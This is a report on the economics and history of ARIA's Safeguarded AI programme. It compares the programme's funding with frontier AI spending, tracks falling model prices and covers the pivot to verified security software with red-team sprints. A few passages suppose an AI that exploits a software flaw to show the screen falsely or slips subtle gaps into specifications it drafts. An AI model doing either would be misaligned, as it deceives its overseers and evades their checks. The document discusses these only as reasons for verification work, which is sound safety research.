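The table omits DARPA, the US defence research agency, so it understates public spending on proofs. DARPA's HACMS programme showed about a decade ago that formally verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by expert hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, was ARIA's incoming chief executive in late 2025. But HACMS verified conventional software, and DARPA's later formal-methods programmes also deal mostly with software written by people or machines, not with AI systems acting in the world.

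The UK government plans to spend more on other kinds of AI security. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a package worth more than £600m (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It includes £130m for AI cyber defence, according to Stan (*UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*, 2026). Ingham lists £165m for biosecurity and £120m for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models (*Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, 2026). The institute's share alone is twice ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. The government could eventually spend some of the cyber money on verified software, which would make it a customer as well as a funder.

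### Private money for machine-checked reasoning

Investors have put about seven times as much into three companies that work on machine-checked reasoning as ARIA has committed to Safeguarded AI. Axiom raised $64m in a seed round in October 2025 and $200m in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Harmonic raised $120m in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45bn, bringing its total funding to $295m. Pramaana Labs raised $27m in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). Investors value Axiom at $1.6bn, but a valuation is a poor guide to how much a company can spend.

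Axiom trains models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. In December 2025 its system got a perfect score on the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The system has also proved a 20-year-old conjecture in number theory that one of Axiom's mathematicians had repeatedly failed to prove. The company trains its next models on the checked proofs and now wants to sell verification to businesses that use AI-written code.

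A bounded system needs both a prover of this kind and a world model, which proofs about pure mathematics or a sorting program don't require. Even for ordinary code, someone has to decide what the specification should be.

Pramaana comes closer to ARIA's gatekeeper. It rewrites the rules of a field, such as the US tax code, in a formal language. A conventional language model answers the customer's question, the system restates the answer as a formal claim, and a proof engine tries to prove the claim from the rules. If the proof fails, the customer gets no answer, and the engine identifies the rule that the answer breaks. The company reports that it has never verified an answer that turned out to be wrong.

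Tax suits this method because its rules are already written in law, so the world model is mostly a translation of that text. Medical diagnosis, another of Pramaana's markets, is harder. A proof can show that a diagnosis follows from a clinical protocol and a list of symptoms, but not that the list is complete or that the protocol is right for the patient. Translating everyday language into a formal claim can also introduce errors, and a correct proof of the wrong claim would still pass. Pramaana also checks answers one at a time, while ARIA wanted to certify controllers that act continuously on physical systems. Most of the $586m therefore funds provers, which bounded AI can use, and little of it funds bounded AI itself.

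### Three ratios

ARIA's £59m comes to about $22m a year if spread evenly over three and a half years. The four technology companies plan to spend about 33,000 times as much on capital projects in 2026. This ratio exaggerates the gap in spending on AI development, because the companies' data centres also run ordinary cloud services and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. It also compares a research grant with the cost of serving more than a billion users.

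For Anthropic alone, the ratio is about 3,100 to 1 if its third-quarter operating costs continue for a year. Those costs include answering paying customers' requests as well as developing new models. ARIA also isn't the only funder of bounded AI, and its researchers use decades of work on proof assistants that universities and governments already paid for.

The three reasoning companies do better, as everything they are known to have raised would cover about three days of Anthropic's operating costs. But they raised that money over several years and have presumably not spent it all. Anthropic's costs recur every day, and its customers pay for nearly all of them.

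None of these ratios compares spending on the same task. A verified controller for a power grid competes with other grid controllers, whose developers may spend a few million pounds, not with everything Anthropic sells. For a narrow application, the two sides' budgets could be fairly close. The larger ratios matter more if bounded systems have to replace general-purpose AI in most of its uses, as Dalrymple's original plan required.

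### People and pay

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 projects in mathematical theory, 11 active and seven closed. University researchers lead most of them, though a few leaders work independently or at small institutes. Assuming a researcher costs £120,000 a year with overheads, the programme's average spending of £17m a year can support about 140 people.

OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in late 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that December. That is nearly 30 for each of those 140. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff include salespeople and lawyers, the company has grown since, and other frontier companies employ thousands more. There are also many specialists in formal verification at universities, chipmakers and software companies whom ARIA doesn't fund. Still, the staff ratio is about a thousandth of the ratio for capital spending. If progress on bounded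 systems depends mainly on a few people having good ideas, the staff ratio is more relevant.

Pay makes it hard to recruit more of those people. OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5m per employee, according to the same report. ARIA's entire yearly spending on Safeguarded AI would cover the share awards of 15 OpenAI employees.

The work also needs rare combinations of skills. ARIA wants its cybersecurity teams to know security engineering, proof engineering and AI-assisted development, and it runs a matching service for applicants who lack one of the three. The theory can be even more specialised. Dalrymple's early design relied on infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning about uncertainty when nobody can assign exact probabilities. According to Kolly and Segerie, Vanessa Kosoy, one of its inventors, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood the main series of papers on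 it. ARIA later funded a project by Kosoy, which has since closed.

Dalrymple ended ARIA's 2024 plan with a list of unsolved problems, including whether the machine-learning work would attract strong enough people already in the UK or willing to move there. A later edition of the plan concentrated this work in a single organisation. The 2025 call for applicants offered that organisation £18m over two years, equivalent to $12m a year, for staff, computing and high-grade security.

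The conditions of ARIA's award made hiring harder. The organisation had to be a nonprofit, so it could not offer shares, and foreign staff had to be willing to move to the UK. Applicants needed at least £3.6m in conditional funding from elsewhere, and ARIA preferred them to have letters from people who had agreed to join if the bid succeeded. Some researchers would accept much lower pay to work on safety for a public-interest organisation. But ARIA cancelled the award before choosing a winner, so nobody found out whether enough of them would join.

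### Would a full world model cost less than the Large Hadron Collider?

ARIA's budget pays for tools and demonstrations. A bounded system as broadly capable as Dalrymple first imagined would need a world model covering much of science and human society. Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that Dalrymple agreed it would be one of the largest scientific projects in history, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

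The collider cost roughly $5bn to build, which is about 60 times ARIA's budget but equals only two and a half days of the capital spending that the four largest technology companies together plan for 2026. If Dalrymple is right, one of them could pay for the whole model without much difficulty.

However, the estimate has no itemised budget behind it. Kolly and Segerie noted that nobody had yet run even a small simulation of the required kind, so the computing cost was unknown. It was also unclear how much of the living world and human civilisation the model would have to include. Dalrymple could reduce the cost by leaving some science out of the model. It would not need unsolved particle physics, for example, because a cautious AI could avoid experiments that depend on it.

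One objection is that even a much smaller task could be expensive. Suppose a computer's owner wants a guarantee that the screen always shows truthfully which program is running. An AI could defeat this by exploiting an undiscovered software flaw. To rule that out, the world model would seem to need either a list of every undiscovered flaw or a computer whose hardware and software have been proved free of them. If such computers cost far more than ordinary ones, a guarantee about the whole world could hardly be cheaper than a particle accelerator.

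One reply is that the model can be cautious instead of complete. During training, it would reject any action that might exploit a flaw, even if it could not tell whether the flaw existed. The developers would then have to prove something about each action, which is easier than proving something about the whole computer. This answers part of the objection, but an AI that must avoid every action that might exploit a flaw will refuse many harmless and useful ones, so the builders would save money on the model but get a less useful AI. The comparison with the collider also covers only construction, and verified hardware or repeated proofs for new software would add costs for as long as the system runs.

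### Can a small budget be enough?

The strongest reason for thinking so is that builders of bounded systems can rent frontier models instead of training their own. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected ordinary frontier progress to supply many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to develop with a dedicated team. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on better mathematical reasoning then also helps people who want to prove things about AI.

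Certificates also help because they are easy to check. For example, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If it always falls as the system runs, the system must settle down. A neural network can search for such a function, and the checker only has to confirm that it has the right properties, so a team can build the checker without a frontier company's budget.

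Open-source tools could attract further effort at no cost to ARIA. Dalrymple hoped that frontier companies would train their models on ARIA's toolkit, since a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. The second thesis compares its most ambitious goal to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which became the basis of a large database industry. The relational model shows that a small amount of theory can have an enormous effect, though it also took companies with money to turn the theory into products.

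Public funders have adopted a similar strategy elsewhere in AI. In June 2026 UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, announced £60m for two laboratories, one working on open-source AI for widely available hardware and the other on training without vast central computing. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) described this as an admission that the UK can't match big technology companies in cash and computing. Neither laboratory's stated aim is verification, but cheaper open models would reduce the cost of verification.

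But unconstrained competitors can rent frontier models too, and they don't have to pay for the world model or the proof. Frontier progress lowers the cost of both products, so it narrows the gap only if verification costs fall faster than other costs. Renting also leaves bounded systems dependent on a few suppliers' prices and terms. Stan quotes a UK minister making a similar point about AI cyber defence: "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

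ARIA wants many AI agents to search for proofs in parallel, over formal models that may be several orders of magnitude larger than today's. A short certificate reduces the computing needed to check a proof, but finding the proof can still require expensive computing. The search may also fail, and a large company can afford many failed searches.

Data and expert labour are harder to share between projects than software. A model of one country's power grid needs measurements from that grid and engineers who can audit the result. Pramaana builds a separate verification system for each use, each with its own specialists, such as a former head of the US tax authority for tax. If each verified component cost £3m, roughly what ARIA offers its cybersecurity teams, the full £59m would pay for about 20. A small budget can therefore produce a good common toolkit and a few convincing examples, but it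 can't cover the range of tasks that a frontier model handles at release.

Product engineering adds costs that continue after the research ends. Customers who run a power station or a hospital will want to know who will fix the software in ten years' time. ARIA originally planned for the tooling teams to hand their code to the machine-learning organisation, which would then maintain it. The handover was scheduled for August or September 2027, a few months before the programme is due to end. That organisation will not exist, so ARIA now lists maintenance, documentation and governance of the open-source tools among its unsolved problems.

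Frontier developers could most easily pay for all this. If Anthropic spent a thousandth of its operating costs on bounded systems, it would spend about $70m a year, three times ARIA's average. A company might fund this work because it expected customers to pay for guarantees, because a regulator required them, or because its own staff wanted them. Without such a reason, developers will keep spending the money on models that already bring in $17bn a quarter.

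## How fast does general-purpose AI become cheaper and more capable?

The price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 13 a year, according to the broadest recent estimate. Estimates for particular tasks range from less than 2 to several hundred, partly because the price drops fastest just after a model first reaches that level. The best models also keep improving, and the length of the tasks they can complete as agents doubles every four to seven months.

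### How researchers measure the price of a fixed ability

The *capability price* is the cost of buying a fixed level of AI performance. It differs from the price of the newest model, which buys more ability each year. Researchers measure the capability price by picking a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and finding the cheapest model at each date that reaches it. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time, and the slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

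Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, did this in early 2025 for six benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science on which the original GPT-4 scored about 33%. The table lists each model that set a new low price for that score. Prices are per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price |
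|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI's fitted line shows the price falling by a factor of 40 a year. Using only the first and last prices gives a factor of about 26, so the result depends a good deal on the method. The price dropped 46-fold in under three months in early 2024 and then hardly moved for the rest of the year. The score is also low, given that guessing gets 25%.

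Across benchmarks and scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, with a median of 50. These figures are probably too high as a guide to what users pay. They leave out reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write long working notes before they answer. Developers may also have tuned their models to well-known tests. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI gave both reasons for no longer relying on the figures and suggested a factor of very roughly 5 to 10.

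### Estimates that count the whole cost

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the token problem by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points and has a 90% interval of 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. These rates cover only models that at some point offered the best score for their price. Costs fell more slowly across all models.

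How fast prices fell also depended heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band.

The estimate of 13 comes from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026), which used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The yearly factor was 7 to 10 for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. The price of a given level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

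*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 analysis by the software company CatalystNeuro, found that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth as much as a year earlier, and that the decline was speeding up. In one of its examples, an early model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in early 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 1/725 of the earlier price.

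One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors are paying for part of the price cut. But even if OpenAI doubled its prices to cover its costs, that would undo only about three months of decline at 13-fold a year. A subsidy that keeps growing would distort the trend much more.

The other reader argued that the price of finished work includes retries, checking and human sign-off, and expected this "price of trust" to fall much more slowly. That seems likely, and it affects both sides. A company that puts a general-purpose model in charge of something important also has to pay for supervision, which benchmark prices don't include.

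### Why the price falls

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes of falling prices by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hosting companies compete to serve these models, so their price should stay close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score from open models fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for algorithmic efficiency, meaning anything that lets a model do the same task with less computation. The annual price decline across all models was larger by a factor of 1.15, which may reflect shrinking profit margins. On the mathematics problems, the same method gives factors of 3.3 for algorithms and about 2.5 for margins.

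The algorithmic figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond, but it is still the most relevant one for a buyer because it concerns the cost of running a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four measures of efficiency and gives this one half the weight for a similar reason.

Training has become more efficient too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same one. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic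 operations to train. He still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Small developers may gain much less from better algorithms than frontier developers do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements work better at larger scales. A team that trains its own small controller may therefore get only part of the benefit that Ho and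 colleagues measured.

Renting or downloading a model gives such a team more of the benefit. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and sell most of the large model's ability at a much lower price. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models are more brittle and perform better on benchmarks than on other tasks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as agents, which would eventually slow the fall in prices for agent work.

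Competition pushes AI companies to pass the savings on to customers. In Stanford HAI's (2026) comparison of models by human votes, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March, which means people would prefer the highest-rated of these to the lowest-rated only about 53% of the time. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A seller that charges a high price for a new ability therefore has only a few months before buyers can run something similar themselves.

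### Muse Wonder and Muse Ember

Meta introduced its Muse Wonder model in October 2026 and had added a low-cost version, Muse Ember, by 9 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Wonder at 44 and Ember at 36 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, but found that Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, November 2026).

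A buyer who needs only Ember's level of capability can therefore save 98%, while one who needs Wonder's level would have to wait about 18 months for the same saving if prices fall 13-fold a year. Neither model is enough for a buyer who needs the best available, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 65.

Cheap models are especially useful when a computer can check the answer. Suppose Ember can find a certain proof in only 5% of attempts. For the price of one attempt by Wonder, a developer could run Ember 50 times and have a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The true chance would be lower, because the attempts would often fail for the same reason, but the proof checker would identify any success at almost no cost. A company that uses Ember to write medical advice has no such checker, so it couldn't automatically pick out a good answer from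 50 attempts. Falling prices therefore help proof search more than they help many of the tasks that unconstrained AI does.

### Why bills rise anyway

Reaching a fixed score gets cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model rises 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a better result takes a hundred times as much computation, the total cost rises tenfold. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending on each test, but the share was much smaller for mathematics and software.

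Token prices can also be misleading. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that they halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Both prices fall less than twofold a year, far slower than the price of a given level of capability, because each year's mid-range model is much better than the last.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that these bills will persist. He says reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, mainly teaches it to make use of longer outputs. The developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for the longer output every time the model is used. Epoch AI replied that the added cost is temporary for any particular task. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer model needed 5 million. Its tokens were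 more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year.

Both can be right, because users keep moving on to harder tasks. They also buy more as the price falls, which economists call the Jevons paradox. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about once a month. That pace can't continue for long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, but it shows how quickly agents can use up the savings from lower prices. An agent works for hours, reading files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes, and uses tokens at every step.

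The rising bills are an opportunity for bounded systems, because some buyers don't need the most capable AI. A power company's controller, for example, doesn't need to prove new theorems. If the controller's task stays the same for years, a bounded system has to compete with the falling price of that fixed ability. Frontier progress matters only if it makes possible new uses that the company comes to want.

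### How quickly agents improve

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of just over four months since 2023. The horizon grows about threefold a year at the slower rate and about sevenfold at the faster one.

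The estimates for single models are much less certain. METR's first estimate of the 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Strong models complete nearly all of METR's tasks, so few hard tasks remain to locate the point where they start to fail. A 50% success rate is also poor for anything dangerous. The horizon at 80% success is much shorter, and both figures provide almost no information for someone who needs a failure rate of one in a million.

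Other measures suggest that progress has sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's combined capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text after their initial training. The models' prediction error on OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. These figures cover one company and one kind of text, and error falling seven times faster doesn't mean that abilities are growing seven times faster.

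AI may be speeding up its own development. Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to METR findings reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers on both sides remain very unsure how to interpret it.

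### When general models overtake specialised ones

A bounded system is nearly always specialised, because its builders can only prove things about the environment they have modelled. General models have often come to outperform AI built for a specific task.

In March 2023, Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model. About half of its training text came from the company's archive of financial documents, which no competitor could copy. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 did much better than BloombergGPT at judging the tone of financial news and answering questions about company accounts. But small models trained for a single task still did better than GPT-4 at some jobs, such as identifying the names of people and organisations.

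Something similar happened in mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system built to write proofs in Lean, helped solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took days. A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

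Dedicated provers kept pace at first. Harmonic's system also solved five problems in 2025, and it wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check them, while the general models' proofs needed human graders. This difference matters a lot for a bounded system, because its gatekeeper can only accept proofs that a machine can check. But frontier models can now produce machine-checked proofs too, so a specialised prover has to compete on cost or reliability.

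Specialised models have remained in use where the data are very unlike text. Biologists still widely use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from databases of known structures. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge help from language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. These counts measure use rather than quality, and the same scientist may use both. A general-purpose agent can also run AlphaFold as a tool, so better agents may increase AlphaFold's use.

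The need for fast responses also protects some specialized systems from competition with general-purpose AI. A controller that has to respond within milliseconds can't wait for a large model to write out its reasoning, and a small network on a cheap chip costs almost nothing per decision. Most bounded systems for physical equipment are of this kind. They face less direct competition than a bounded legal adviser would, but a general-purpose model could still design an uncertified controller that is just as small and fast.

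### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives the best-known explanation of why specialised AI designs are overtaken by general ones. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective." In his examples, which include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helped at first, but simpler methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computing became cheaper.

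This argument counts against the parts of a bounded system that people write by hand, such as world models. If experts spend three years describing a power grid in equations that people can read, a network trained on the grid's data may predict it better by the time they finish. Proof search, which machines do, is a general method that improves with more computing, so by the same argument it should progress rapidly.

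However, Sutton's argument concerns methods and has little bearing on whether a product should do one job or many. AlphaFold, for example, does one job but learned it from data with a great deal of computing. Human effort also still matters a lot in preparing data, which contributed three times as much as model design in Patel and Han's experiment. And Sutton's examples are all judged on average performance. More computing can make a controller fail less often, but the owner still has to decide what it must never do.

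### The rate that a bounded competitor has to match

For most tasks, the price of unconstrained AI falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. For tasks that models could already do two or more years ago, the factor is about 2 to 5. For tasks that models have only just become able to do, the price may fall by a factor of 30 to 75 in the first year, so that year is the worst time to start a long verification project that has to compete on price.

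Builders of bounded systems can rent the same models at the same falling prices, but to keep up they also have to reduce the cost of verification. Suppose unconstrained AI does a job for $90 and a guarantee adds $10, making the bounded version 11% more expensive. If AI prices fall 13-fold in a year, the unconstrained version will then cost about $7. If verification still costs $10, the bounded version will cost $17, nearly two and a half times as much. To keep the premium at 11%, its builders would have to cut the cost of verification 13-fold as well.

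The guarantee still adds only $10, though. A customer who runs the job once to set the controls of a dam will hardly notice that, but the ratio will matter to someone who runs it a million times a day.

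## How did fast frontier progress change ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme?

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of its programme that would have tested whether a provably safe AI controller could outperform an ordinary one. Frontier models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple saw much less value in paying a dedicated team to develop similar abilities. The programme now builds tools for AI-written proofs and funds teams that use them to secure important software. None of its projects directly compares certified with uncertified AI.

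### Three claims to refute

In the original plan, Dalrymple gave each of the programme's three technical areas a sceptical claim to disprove.

| Technical area | Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can write a formal definition of safety for a system that acts in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians model their own systems and write specifications for them |
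| Machine learning | Even with a specification, it wouldn't be economically competitive to train AI that provably meets it | A trained controller with proven limits on its risk, which performs better and copes better with shocks than uncertified controllers |
| Applications | Even if such AI existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that keeps a certified system running in its real operations |

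The models in the first demonstration had to fit together. If an epidemic model included a lockdown, for example, a connected model of the power grid would have to show the change in demand.

The second demonstration set a high standard, because the controller had to beat its rivals on ordinary performance as well as carry a guarantee. But it would have run in simulation, so a win could not have shown that the world model was accurate. The applications teams were to supply the benchmarks, and Dalrymple looked for fields that already had a working controller to compare with. He thought success in any one area would be valuable, but only success in all three would show a workable path to safe, transformative AI.

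### How ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award

ARIA funded the areas in stages, starting with mathematical theory. Dalrymple had planned to fund applications last, but moved them to second after reviewers urged him to find out users' needs early. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One project, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

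ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the programme's machine learning work, after which one organisation would receive £18m. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a listing for grant applicants, advertised the funding call in June 2025.

Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November. He said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that ARIA would probably select "zero successful teams", because many of the abilities it wanted to pay for would soon be developed without its funding. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop the competition immediately. Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but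 he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

The award would have run for two years. At the rates METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete grows roughly 10- to 50-fold in that time. A team that spent its first year adapting one generation of models might have found that the next generation could do the same work without adaptation.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

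ARIA moved the £18m into tools for writing and checking proofs. In early 2026 it also dropped a planned second round of applications in fields such as energy and telecommunications. Existing projects could finish, and a few might receive extensions, but the new focus was cybersecurity.

On its programme page, ARIA gives a reason for the change besides speed. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that frontier progress had proved this assumption false. Attackers who can obtain a dangerous model have no reason to use it through a gatekeeper.

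Around the same time, Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor and Nora Ammann replaced him as director. She had worked on the programme since before its launch and had effectively been running it alongside him. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann says the direction changed because of the pace of frontier AI and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now tries to make society more resilient to powerful AI.

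Because of the second reason, the programme stopped depending on trust between rival developers. Dalrymple's demonstrations were supposed to persuade them to accept a joint restriction, which each would accept only if it trusted the others. Verified security software doesn't require that trust, because a water company with a verified firewall is better protected even if nobody else installs one. But the programme no longer offers a way to keep the most powerful AI inside bounded systems.

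### Tools for fleets of AI agents

Ammann starts from a growing gap between writing software and checking it. AI agents can write more code in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but nobody can yet verify it at that pace.

Existing proof tools were designed for people. ARIA wants a shared store in which thousands of agents could work on programs, specifications and proofs at once. Each agent would work on its own copy, try several routes to a proof and merge the successful one with other agents' work. The store could reject any new entry without a valid proof. It would also record failed attempts so that other agents could learn from them.

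If machines write the proofs, human reviewers can focus on the specification and the assumptions behind it. ARIA is therefore funding interfaces that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It hopes a small group of people could then supervise a far larger number of agents.

Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker would catch a false proof from an untrustworthy AI, but not a subtle gap in a specification that the AI drafted and the human reviewers approved.

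### Verified security software in eight-week sprints

In November 2025, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. He also expected faster results from software than from physical systems.

The case for starting with software is partly that it is easier to specify. In its *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* call for proposals (2026), ARIA argues that an attack over a network works only if code behaves in a way its designers didn't intend, so a proof that rules out all such behaviour would prevent these attacks. The argument doesn't cover attacks that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' software or measure physical signals from a computer. ARIA estimates that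 attacks on code alone account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

The call asks for "blue teams" to build security-critical software and prove its main security properties. They work in eight-week sprints:

1. For six weeks, a blue team builds and verifies a component against a stated specification and threat model.
2. For one week, an independent red team, which has been able to watch the work throughout, tries to break the component.
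3. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

The programme needs the red team because a proof can be valid even if the specification omits a real line of attack. The short sprints are meant to address the problem that undermined the machine-learning award, since a team can choose a harder target within weeks if models improve sharply.

By late November 2026, ARIA had announced eight projects worth £22m in total, slightly more than the £20m it had planned. Their subjects ranged from containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. There were no results on the programme page. Teams that started on schedule on 1 September would have finished one sprint and most of a second by early December. The call remains open to more blue teams, but all the projects must end by November 2027.

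### Did frontier companies make the test unnecessary?

The cancellation is weak evidence about whether guarantees are affordable. ARIA stopped the competition before anyone had trained a controller with the money, so it produced no results showing whether certified AI costs too much or performs badly.

Dalrymple's defence is that frontier companies now develop, at their own expense, abilities that ARIA would have paid for. He was right about proof search. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, in which off-the-shelf language models had to write code that provably met each of 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a stronger example. Developers of Lean used a general-purpose model, with no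 special training in theorem proving, to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib, and then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Frontier models have since proved far harder theorems.

But the award covered more than proof search. Its four technical objectives were to turn experts' knowledge into formal models, to reason consistently about those models, to certify that plans and actions are safe, and to train controllers that a verifier can check. The first three have obvious uses in science, mathematics and programming, so frontier companies have good commercial reasons to pursue them. They have less reason to pursue the fourth, since their products don't need to be easy to verify. Neither the benchmark nor the zlib project tested the fourth objective. Dalrymple expected many of the abilities, though not necessarily all, to arrive by default.

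ARIA still has to pay to use what the companies have developed. It expects each blue team to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. A full 15-month project would have time for eight sprints, so it could spend £1.6m on computing, more than half of the average award of £2.75m. Much of that money will presumably pay for running AI models, which replaces some of what ARIA would have spent on developing AI.

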